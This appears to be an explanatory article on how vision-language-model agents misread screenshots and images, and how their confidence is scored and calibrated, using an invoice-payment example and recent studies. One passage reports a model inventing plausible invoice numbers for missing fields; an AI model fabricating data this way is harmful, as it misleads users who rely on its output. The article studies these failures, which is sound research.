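# Perceptual uncertainty and abstention in agents built on vision-language models

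## What does it mean for an agent to misread a screen, and to doubt its reading?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding a program that interprets its output as commands, such as a click at a given position, and carries them out on a computer, phone or robot. The agent's actions depend on what the model reads from a screenshot or camera image, and some of those readings are wrong. Perceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about what the image shows. Abstention means withholding an answer or action, whether the agent declines, asks a person or hands the case over. Researchers who study the two together examine whether an agent can tell when it has probably misread an image, and whether it then responds sensibly.

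Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice for 1,830. The model reads the total as 1,880, the agent types that amount into a payment form, and its next command is a click on Pay. The agent has understood the request and its steps are reasonable, but the model has misread one digit.

### From screenshot to click

Two guides for developers, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and Google's *Computer use*, describe nearly the same loop:

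1. The developer's application sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot.
2. The model takes in the image as a grid of patches. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Anthropic's *Vision* gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels. Each patch becomes one visual token, the image counterpart of the word fragments in which a language model takes in text.
3. The model generates text that contains the name of an action and its details, such as a left click at coordinate (512, 742) or a string to type.
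4. The application scales the coordinates to the real display and performs the action.
5. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action.

No step in this loop records what the model read. The model may write "the total is 1,880" before its command, but if it goes straight to typing the amount, the keystrokes are the only trace of the reading. Claude can also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request, and the application runs them in order. The agent could therefore fill in the amount and press Pay before the model receives another image. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the group.

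### Where detail goes missing

Downscaling can remove much of a screenshot's detail before the model sees it. Claude models older than version 4.7 accept at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge of an image, and newer ones accept 2,576. According to Anthropic, a screenshot from a 4K display (3840×2160) shrinks to 1456×819 under the older limit, which keeps about 14% of the pixels, and to 2576×1449 under the newer one, which keeps about 45%. A laptop screenshot can lose about as much as a 4K one does under the older limit. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a MacBook screen of 3456×2234 pixels that reaches the model at roughly 1372×887, with no setting to change this. OpenAI also downsizes images. In its *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 image falls from 35,344 patches to 2,500 at the "high" detail level.

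If the digits of the invoice total are 20 pixels tall on the 4K display, they are under 8 pixels tall when the screenshot is scaled to a width of 1456, and the whole amount is roughly as wide as a single patch. An 8 differs from a 3 by two short strokes on its left side, which are now about a pixel thick. Icons shrink too, and Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen, which is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 image. It lists look-alike elements close to the target as another cause of wrong clicks.

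Resizing does not explain every misreading. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of vision-language models transcribing historical Uruguayan documents, describes models that swapped one person's name or one country for another while keeping the sentence grammatical. In most cases the original words were clearly legible. The study attributes the swaps to what the models had learned about likely names, which overrode the text in the image.

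It is unclear how often agents fail because they misread the screen. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the failures of an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the rate for a misread screen state was 73.1%. The rate for a misunderstood goal or plan was 82.6%, and one task could carry several labels, so the two must often have occurred together. In contrast, *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated phone apps, reports a manual audit that found one error of perception or extraction in 1,287 steps. The audit was made to explain failures on numerical tasks and covered a single app, and the paper treats the near-zero rate as unconfirmed elsewhere. The two papers also categorize errors differently. Choi and colleagues' category includes wrongly taking a dialog to be open or a list to be sorted,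 which is much broader than getting a number wrong.

Scanned documents are the setting closest to the invoice. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 70 questions whose answers lie in scanned U.S. Treasury volumes. Most failed attempts returned a wrong number, and the most common cause was a misread digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts on clear scans and 12% on very blurry ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 62% to 60%. The agents had a hosted document reader to turn pages into text, so some digits may have been wrong before they reached the agent's own model.

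### How one digit becomes a payment

If an agent's click misses, the next screenshot shows an unchanged page and the model can try again. This works only when the model checks the screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded, and suggests a prompt telling it to evaluate the screenshot after every step.

Even a careful check of that kind would not catch the misread invoice, because it compares the screen with a plan that already contains the misreading. After the click on Pay, the new screenshot shows a completed payment of 1,880, as planned. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, documents a milder case in which an agent had all it needed after its fifth interaction but misperceived the page, kept acting and ended with a wrong answer.

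Most errors on a computer are easy to undo, since a wrong tab can be closed and a wrong entry restored. A sent payment usually can't be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about clicks. An agent can often recover from a click that lands just beside its target, but if it hits some other control, it may set off something the user never asked for. In Google's version of the loop, a safety system can classify an action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked. Asking for confirmation before the agent clicks Pay would help if the user compared the amount with the invoice, but a user who sees only "Pay 1,880?" and remembers a similar figure will probably approve it.

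### Three things to be unsure about

Perceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about what the image shows, such as whether a digit on an invoice is a 3 or an 8. An agent about to pay can also be unsure what the user wants or what to do next. If the user wrote "pay the invoice" and two invoices from the same supplier are open, a sharper image of either would not show which one the user meant. If the agent does not know which of two menus leads to the payment form, it can reasonably try one to find out.

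Papers draw these distinctions differently. Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, use "perceptual uncertainty" for an agent's failure to find the relevant element on a crowded screen, which they address by filtering the list of elements before the model chooses. Their "decision uncertainty" covers both hard reasoning and vague requests, such as a coffee order that doesn't specify a sweetness level, so the agent has to ask. In the sense used here, an agent that cannot find the search box may have a perceptual problem or may be looking on the wrong page. An agent that chooses the right button but clicks beside it makes a different kind of error, one of grounding, the step that turns an instruction such as "click Save" into a position on the screen.

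The distinction matters in practice because a single confidence score can obscure it. An agent that reports 70% confidence in pressing Pay might doubt the digit it read, its choice of invoice or the form, and each doubt calls for a different response.

### Four responses to a doubtful reading

An agent that doubts its reading can get a better view before it acts by zooming in, scrolling, moving the camera, or taking a new screenshot or photograph. This takes an extra step and some computation. It can ask the user ("The total looks like 1,830 or 1,880. Which is it?"), which takes the user's attention and helps only if the user knows or can check. It can decline to pay the invoice and report why, which leaves the task undone. Or it can act anyway, which is often right, since an agent that stopped to ask about every blurry icon would be useless, and when a step is easy to undo, a wrong guess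 is less trouble than a question. In the invoice example, the agent has good reason not to act yet, because the payment is hard to reverse and it can get a better view with one command.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

The right response depends on whether the image contains the evidence. The total an agent needs may be below the visible part of the page or behind a pop-up, in which case it has to scroll or close the pop-up, because zooming in won't reveal the number. Anthropic describes a harder case, in which the operating system draws drop-down menus outside the area the browser screenshot captures. The model never sees the menu it has to use, and does better with the keyboard. Evidence can also be out of date. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 agent failures to screenshots or other screen data that no longer matched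 the live screen, and *OS-Omni* (2026) lists acting before a page has finished loading among the typical failures of agents that work from screenshots alone. The obvious remedy is to wait and take a new screenshot.

A kitchen robot faces a similar problem when it is told to fetch the sugar and there are two identical jars on the shelf, both with their labels turned to the wall. The robot has to turn a jar or move its camera. If it can do neither, it should ask or decline.

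When the evidence is missing and the agent has no way to get it, the agent may invent an answer. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a study of models extracting data from receipts, found that Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible invoice number to fill the required field when the receipt had none. When a total was missing, models added up the line items and made arithmetic errors.

In the other case, the evidence is in the image but the model misreads it. The invoice total is large and sharp, and the model still outputs 1,880. Or the jar's label faces the camera in good light and reads "Salt", and the model outputs "Sugar", perhaps because the jar stands next to the flour. A new picture may well produce the same mistake. In the Treasury experiment, each agent tried each question three times, and Tambi and colleagues counted 72 agent-question pairs in which the agent gave the same wrong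 number every time. An independent check is more promising, such as the line items on the invoice, a separate text-recognition program, the barcode on the jar, or the user. One of the Treasury questions depended on a faint 8 that looks like a 6. Three separate calculations from other figures in the volume all give the 8, but of 30 attempts, only 11 got the answer right and 16 answered with the 6.

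Downscaling falls between the two cases. The screen clearly shows 1,830, but the shrunken image may no longer preserve the difference between a 3 and an 8, in which case the model lacks the evidence to tell which digit it is. Enlarging the shrunken copy would not restore that detail. The zoom command in Anthropic's tool works because it captures the chosen region from the display again, at full resolution.

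### Having a doubt, expressing it, acting on it

A model's doubt has to be defined as something measurable, such as a quantity in its computation that tends to differ when the reading is wrong. The simplest candidate is the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Suppose that, for one digit of an amount, the model gives 55% to an 8 and 45% to a 3. It will most likely type the 8, and the typed amount will look the same as if the probability had been 99%. Software that logs the probabilities can recover the doubt as a confidence score, but outsiders can't do this for many commercial models. Kumar and colleagues scored the risk of wrong clicks from the internal states of four open models, but had no access to such data for the three commercial systems they tested.

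An agent expresses doubt by putting it into words or a number, such as "the third digit is hard to read" or "60% sure". A model can do this without any underlying signal of uncertainty, for example by attaching the same caution to every amount it reads. It can also have such a signal and not report it.

An agent acts on a doubt when the doubt changes what it does next. An agent might write that the image is blurry and then press Pay in the same reply, because nothing in its training or software connects the remark to the click. Conversely, if a developer has the application zoom in on every amount before payment, the agent will look cautious even if its model cannot tell a bad reading from a good one.

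Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence about doubt. The wrong numbers in the Treasury experiment don't show that the agents were unaware of misreading. The instructions required a final answer, and a reply without a number counted as a failure, so even an agent that noticed the faint digit had no reason to abstain.

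## How is a model's confidence in its reading obtained and scored?

An agent's behaviour is weak evidence of how uncertain it is, so researchers compute a confidence score for each reading and compare the scores with a record of which readings were right. Kumar and colleagues tested 27 ways to compute such a score for clicks, but only eight also work on commercial models that return only text and coordinates. The rest need the model's token probabilities, its hidden states (the long lists of numbers it computes to produce each token) or its attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others.

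### Asking the model

The simplest method is to prompt the model to add a confidence between 0 and 100 to its answer, which the software then extracts from the reply. This uses only a few extra tokens, but some models don't comply. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tried three prompts on SmolVLM, a small open model, with five trial questions about food photographs. The best prompt produced a usable number once. Otherwise the model only named the dish.

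One can also ask a yes-or-no question. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability that the model gives to "True" or "yes". This score, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study of text-only models. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, apply it to vision-language models and normalise it:

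P(True) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Computing this score takes one short extra run and access to the token probabilities. Without that access, one can ask the question many times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests both methods.

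Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation is hard partly because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. It improved when the model was first shown many of its own alternative answers. A model that has produced both 1,830 and 1,880 for the same invoice, and is shown both, can at least compare the two readings. But it still has to choose between them using the same image at the same resolution.

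### Token probabilities

Suppose again that a model reads the invoice total as 1,880 and is torn over the third digit. Each digit is one token, and their probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.99. (The comma makes no difference here.) There are several ways to turn these four numbers into one:

- Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, 0.53.
- Averaging them gives the mean token probability, 0.88, which is the internal score Ferdous uses.
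- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. It is 1.17 here, and 1 would mean complete certainty.
- Entropy takes in the alternatives as well. At each position it is −Σ p log p over all possible tokens. If the other 45% at the third digit goes to a 3, the entropy there is 0.69, and if the remaining 1% at each other digit goes to a single rival, it is 0.06 there. The mean token entropy is 0.21.

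A mean of 0.88 looks like a fairly confident reading, although one digit is close to a coin toss. If the model writes "The total due on this invoice is 1,880" and gives each of the seven opening words a probability of 0.99, the mean rises to 0.95, while the product falls from 0.53 to 0.50 because every extra token lowers it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes false.

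So it matters which tokens the score covers. *HARMONY* (2025) describes a baseline that uses only the first token, which would give 0.99 for the invoice and miss the doubtful digit. Using the lowest probability among the digits would give 0.55 and reflect the doubt. For click coordinates, the score can weight each digit by its place, since an error in the hundreds moves the click much further than an error in the units. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) weights tokens by their importance and by how well the image supports them, and reports better results than with plain probability or entropy.

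None of these scores needs an extra run, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But Google's Gemini models do not expose those probabilities, so the benchmark *VLM-UQBench* (2026) leaves their entries for mean token entropy blank.

### Repeating the reading

The software can run the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Welch and colleagues sample ten answers and use the share that match the most common one as the score. If the model puts 55% on the 8 and 45% on the 3, about five or six of the ten runs would return 1,880, and the score would be close to 0.55. Kumar and colleagues do the same for clicks with five samples, treating clicks within 50 pixels of one another as the same answer.

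Free text is harder to compare, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues dealt with this by measuring entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the total for group c.

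In one example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 because it treats these as three different answers. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. Checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, the grouping was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. For an invoice total, a few formatting rules can do the grouping instead of the smaller model, since "1,880", "1880.00" and "USD 1,880" differ only in format. *HARMONY* also describes a version that doesn't need token probabilities because it counts how many samples fall into each group.

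The main drawback is the compute that sampling requires. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, but even ten samples per step would take a lot of compute for an agent that needs 50 steps to finish a task. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* reports that semantic entropy does slightly better than its own single-run score on certain datasets, but requires much more compute.

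Agreement also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The agents in the Treasury experiment that gave the same wrong number in all three attempts would have scored 100% on agreement.

Changing the input slightly between runs can loosen such habits. Kumar and colleagues reword the instruction three times and, separately, alter the screenshot three times, with stronger colours, added noise or heavier compression. They then measure the entropy over the resulting clicks. If an invoice total changes from 1,830 to 1,880 after mild recompression, little in the image supports the reading.

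A drastic change to the image calls for the opposite interpretation. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how far the model's token probabilities move from those for the full image. Here a small movement is the warning sign, because it suggests that the model would have written much the same without looking. As the model may look carefully and still be torn between two readings, they combine this with entropy:

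visual certainty = log(movement) − log(entropy)

In a test on 1,500 image descriptions written by a small open model, the score was higher for a randomly chosen correct description than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time. Another model, Gemini-3-pro-preview, judged correctness, so its errors may account for part of the remaining 25%. Comparing probabilities in this way requires access to them and one more pass over the existing text.

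### Hidden states

A small classifier can also predict errors from the model's hidden states, after training on the states from readings known to be right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues train both a logistic regression and a small neural network on the fifth of the cases that they keep out of the test. A related method, density estimation, measures how far a new hidden state lies from the average of a reference set, allowing for how much that set varies in each direction. A state far from the reference set suggests that the input is unfamiliar to the model.

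These scores take little extra computation once the classifier is trained, and some are available before the model starts its answer. For example, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use the hidden state at the last image token. However, a classifier depends on the examples used to train it. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict whether a text model would answer a question correctly. On new kinds of task, its predictions were still somewhat informative, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

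| Signal | Access needed | Extra runs per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text only | None, or one short run for a follow-up question |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text only with repeated asking | One short run, or many |
| Token probability, perplexity, entropy | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text only if one counts samples | Five to ten full runs is typical |
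| Altered image or wording | Text only; token probabilities for the masking score | Three per kind of change for Kumar and colleagues; one pass for masking |
| Classifier or density estimate | Hidden states and a set of reference examples | None |

### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models each read 100 invoice totals and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 60 of the readings and gets 57 of them right. It states 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right.

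Both models are perfectly calibrated, since each confidence level matches the share of right readings at that level. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the readings into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of readings:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

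The calibration error is zero for both models if the bins are ten equal slices of the confidence scale, as in Xiao and colleagues' reliability charts. Kadavath and colleagues instead put the same number of predictions in each of ten bins. With that binning, Model B would score at least 0.045, because a bin of ten readings cannot be exactly 95% right. Differences of a few hundredths between papers may come from the binning.

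The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and reporting 50% confidence every time gives 0.25. Model A scores (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16. The same calculation over Model B's four groups gives about 0.126. Model B scores better because its confidence rises towards 1 on readings that are nearly all correct, and its calibration is no worse.

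AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right reading has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A gives every reading the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance. Model B has 80 right readings and 20 wrong ones, which makes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. In 57 × 17 = 969 of them, the right reading is at 95% and the wrong one at 57.5%, and another 562 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore (969 + 562 / 2) / 1,600, or about 0.78.

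The difference matters when an agent can abstain. In selective prediction, the agent acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which it acts, risk is the error rate among those cases, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. Model A can accept all 100 readings or none, and if it drops some at random to reduce coverage, its risk stays at 20%. Model B can cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining on the 40 doubtful readings, although 23 of them were correct. Choosing the threshold and determining whether the 5% will hold on new invoices is a separate problem.

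The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy among the accepted cases against the share rejected. The area under it is 0.80 for Model A and about 0.915 for Model B, if the software breaks ties at random. A score that rejected all 20 wrong readings first would reach 0.979, so Model B achieves 64% of the possible improvement over random rejection. This fraction is the prediction rejection ratio, the main measure in Welch and colleagues' paper, where 0 means a random order and 1 a perfect one.

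They chose it because the plain areas reward a model for accuracy as well as for identifying which answers are doubtful. Kumar and colleagues use a version that stops once half the cases are rejected, but they found that it still depends on accuracy and advise comparing it only between models of similar accuracy. For clicks, they also check whether the score ranks the misses by their distance from the target, relative to the target's size. A score can separate hits from misses well and still rank the misses badly.

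Many scores are not probabilities. An entropy of 0.21 or a distance in hidden-state space does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so ECE and the Brier score are meaningful only after the score is converted to a probability. Kumar and colleagues use cases outside the test set to fit a monotonically increasing function from score to error rate. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so it can be computed from raw scores.

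Ferdous found something close to the two-model case in a real model, the small Qwen2-VL-2B, answering four-way multiple-choice questions about food photographs. On clean images, its stated confidence and its mean token probability looked alike on a calibration chart, because the model was 99% accurate and both scores were high. But AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the token probability. Those AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer out of 100, so 0.92 means only that this answer ranked below about 92% of the others. The same gap appeared on several kinds of degraded image, where the model made more errors.

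### A right answer can come from a wrong reading

All of these measures need each case labeled right or wrong, and the label nearly always applies to the final answer rather than the reading. Suppose the agent has to decide whether an invoice is above 1,500. A model that misreads 1,830 as 1,880 still correctly answers yes. Ten samples would agree, and the probability of "yes" could reasonably be close to 1, since both readings lead to the same answer. Every measure above would count this as a confident success, but the agent would enter the wrong amount if it then had to fill in the payment form.

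A model can also answer correctly without reading the image. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) shows a model that correctly answered a question about balls from assumptions about their conductivity, without attending to the table in the figure. A classifier trained on answer labels would learn to treat such cases as good readings.

A model can also recognize what a picture shows and still answer a question about it wrongly. Vo and colleagues asked four open models questions that need both recognition and knowledge, such as which country a pictured building is in. To test recognition, they asked each model whether the picture showed the correct item, and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, in about 37% of cases the models passed this check, answered wrongly,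 and still answered wrongly when told the name. On plants and animals the figure was 51% to 64%. Low confidence in such an answer may be justified, but a sharper photograph would not help the model correct it.

They then tested whether confidence scores could tell a damaged image from an unfamiliar subject. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of positive cases, here 31 on a scale of 100. The probability of the answer scored 33, a classifier trained on the answer's token probabilities scored 59, and one trained on the hidden state at the last image token scored 97. The 97 is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers made every damaged image themselves by blurring, adding noise, compressing or downscaling. The classifier may therefore have learned to spot damage, and spotting damage would not catch a model misreading a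 sharp digit. On the broader question of whether the model recognised the subject at all, the same kind of classifier scored 87, against 75 for chance and 77 for the answer's probability.

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer becomes a worse measure of its confidence in its reading. If it writes "the total is 1,880" and a few lines later types 1,880, the second number is little more than a copy, and its probability will be high even if the model was unsure of the first. Welch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with 3,900 questions about photographs. The prediction rejection ratio of the answer's probability was 0.498 when the model answered directly and 0.141 when it reasoned first. They then masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose to 0.475, while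 masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. For an agent, this suggests taking the probability where the amount first appears.

They recommend agreement among samples for models that reason. The evidence is strong on visual mathematics problems, where the ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.684 once the model reasoned. But the ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on naming cat and dog breeds from photographs, the task in their set closest to plain reading. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It tested how well an earlier Qwen model still perceived the image at successive points in its reasoning, and the results declined towards chance. If ten chains of reasoning have all lost track of the image, they can agree or differ for reasons that have little to do with what it shows.

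One can score the reading itself by having the model transcribe the amount before it does anything else, computing the confidence on those digits, and checking them against the true amount. This is feasible for invoices because someone can type in the correct totals, but for most images nobody has written down what a correct reading would contain. Xiao and colleagues train a model to state its confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. They had no labels for correct readings of their training images, so they used their masking-and-entropy score as a substitute.

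## Does a model's stated confidence fall when the image gets worse?

Researchers ask a model the same question about a clean photograph and about darker, blurrier or more heavily compressed copies of it, then check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. In most of these experiments, stated confidence falls much less than accuracy. Internal confidence is usually better at identifying wrong answers, but in small models it can also fail when the image is so bad that the model is close to guessing. The experiments are few and mostly small, and nearly all use photographs, not screenshots.

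### A small model in poor light

Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which have about 2 billion parameters each, one four-way multiple-choice question about each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous damaged every photograph in six ways that imitate phone-camera faults (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking followed by enlarging), each at three severities. With the clean originals, this gave 19 conditions per model and 3,800 answers in total.

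Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. It named 99 of the 100 dishes correctly on clean photographs and at least 87 in every other condition except severe low light, where the photographs kept 15% of their brightness and gained some noise. In that condition it got 22 right, slightly fewer than guessing would give, and its average stated confidence was 0.87.

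Ferdous also computed the AUROC of both scores, which is undefined in the two conditions without errors. In 14 of the other 17, the AUROC of internal confidence was above 0.9. Many of these figures depend on one or two wrong answers, however, including those in the four conditions where Ferdous calls the advantage of internal confidence statistically robust. The conditions with at least five errors are more informative:

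| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium glare | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium shrinking | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Severe shrinking | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

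Internal confidence ranks the answers better in every row except the last. The first seven rows contain 53 wrong answers in total, but every condition uses the same photographs, so a few difficult dishes may account for many of the errors.

In severe low light, accuracy fell by 0.77 from its level on clean photographs, while stated confidence fell by 0.029 and internal confidence by 0.057. The AUROC of internal confidence was 0.62, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance (0.5). SmolVLM followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its average internal confidence fell only from 0.935 to 0.838, and the AUROC of that confidence was 0.54. SmolVLM's internal confidence was generally a weaker guide to whether an answer was correct, and in several milder conditions it was also indistinguishable from chance.

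Ferdous then tried temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated confidence. It divides the log-odds of every confidence score by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a sample of labelled cases. Ferdous fitted the temperature on clean photographs, where Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 0.90 and its accuracy was 99%. Because the model was underconfident there, the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence from 0.90 to about 0.99, which cut the expected calibration error on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same adjustment raised confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98 while only 22% of the answers were right, and the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Calibration also got worse under severe glare and severe shrinking. Since the model's stated confidence is nearly the same in every condition, no single adjustment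 can make it match accuracy on both clean and dark photographs.

The prompt included a worked example with a confidence of 85, and Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may partly explain the near-constant confidence scores. The multiple-choice format also gave models no way to decline when they could not make out a dark photograph. The study has one author and used one set of food photographs, with about 100 answers per condition.

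### Do larger models state better numbers?

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up reported a day after that study, used the same photographs and kinds of damage to compare three versions of Qwen2-VL: the 2-billion-parameter model at normal precision, the same model compressed to 4-bit numbers, and a 7-billion-parameter model also compressed to 4-bit numbers. All three fit on one modest graphics card. The figures below are averages over the 19 conditions.

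| | 2B | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| AUROC, stated | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Replies that contain a confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |

Of the two compressed models, the larger has much better internal confidence but only slightly better stated confidence. It always states a confidence, but in all three low-light conditions that number ranked its answers barely better than chance (0.51 to 0.56). Compressing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but removed much of its internal confidence signal. A developer who compresses a model to run it on a phone or robot and checks only its accuracy could miss the damage to its confidence scores.

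The larger model's internal confidence did fall in low light. Ferdous set a threshold that let the model answer 90% of the clean photographs and applied the same threshold to the damaged ones. Only 39% of the photographs passed in severe low light and 44% in severe glare, and the model answered all of those correctly. With only about 39 answers in low light, the true error rate there could still be as high as about 7%. With the compressed 2B model, 65% of the photographs with severe glare passed, and 18% of those answers were wrong.

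The two studies report different accuracy for the uncompressed 2B model in severe low light, 22% in the first and 60% in the second, and neither paper explains the difference. In the second, Ferdous accepted replies that gave only the name of the dish without the requested format. If the first study marked some of these as wrong, the 22% is partly an artefact of scoring. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though, because in the other 18 conditions the model did worse in the second study, averaging about 92% against 96%. It seems safest to treat the 22% as doubtful. Even at 60% accuracy, a stated confidence of 0.87 would be far too high.

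Greater size does not guarantee a useful internal score either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model in the same family, stayed at about 0.999 on VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about photographs. The score covered every token of the reply. According to the paper, using only the first token would be cleaner for yes-or-no questions, but the score should stay nearly constant under any reasonable alternative. Ferdous's questions, which offer four dish names to choose from, may suit such a score better.

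### The first tests on commercial models, and refusals

Research on models' stated confidence when images are degraded began with commercial models that developers have since replaced. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur and compression, each at five levels of severity. They used 36 everyday questions, 29 deliberately tricky questions about photographs and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

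All three models were overconfident, mostly stating confidence between 80% and 100%. As the damage to the images increased, accuracy on the everyday questions fell slightly and confidence hardly changed. On the tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly for all three models. For example, GPT-4 Vision identified the tag on a sheep's ear in a clean photograph with 95% confidence. With a little noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. Confidence did sometimes fall with image quality. As blur increased on a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's answers changed from Kyoto to Lake Como in Italy and its confidence drifted down, but never below 60%.

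The counting tasks instead asked models for a range that should contain the true count 95% of the time. The ranges contained it less than 25% of the time in most conditions, even on undamaged photographs. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but their ranges were far too narrow.

The models sometimes declined to answer because the image was too distorted, which complicates the results. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that GPT-4 Vision refused more often than the other two models on blurred everyday images, and much more often still when the questions were tricky. It also had the lowest calibration error on both sets. They concluded that refusing can improve calibration, since a model that declines an impossible question avoids a confident wrong answer. However, they excluded refusals from both accuracy and calibration, so a refusal improves the score by removing a case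 that the model would probably have got wrong. It also removes a case on which the model might have stated low confidence. The flat confidence curves therefore cover only the images that a model was willing to answer about, and they omit the doubt it expressed by refusing.

Refusals don't fully explain the differences in calibration, because the three models still differed on noisy everyday images, which they refused about equally often. The kind of damage also mattered. The models were more likely to recognise heavy blur and decline to answer, but they sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, which is made of small dots of colour.

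### What tests of 2026 models measure

Tests of more recent models on damaged images mostly measure something other than confidence in single answers. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) scores the quality of answers about blurred scientific figures. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 on intact figures, 88.9 on blurred ones when the surrounding context could still supply the hidden information, and 81.7 when it couldn't.

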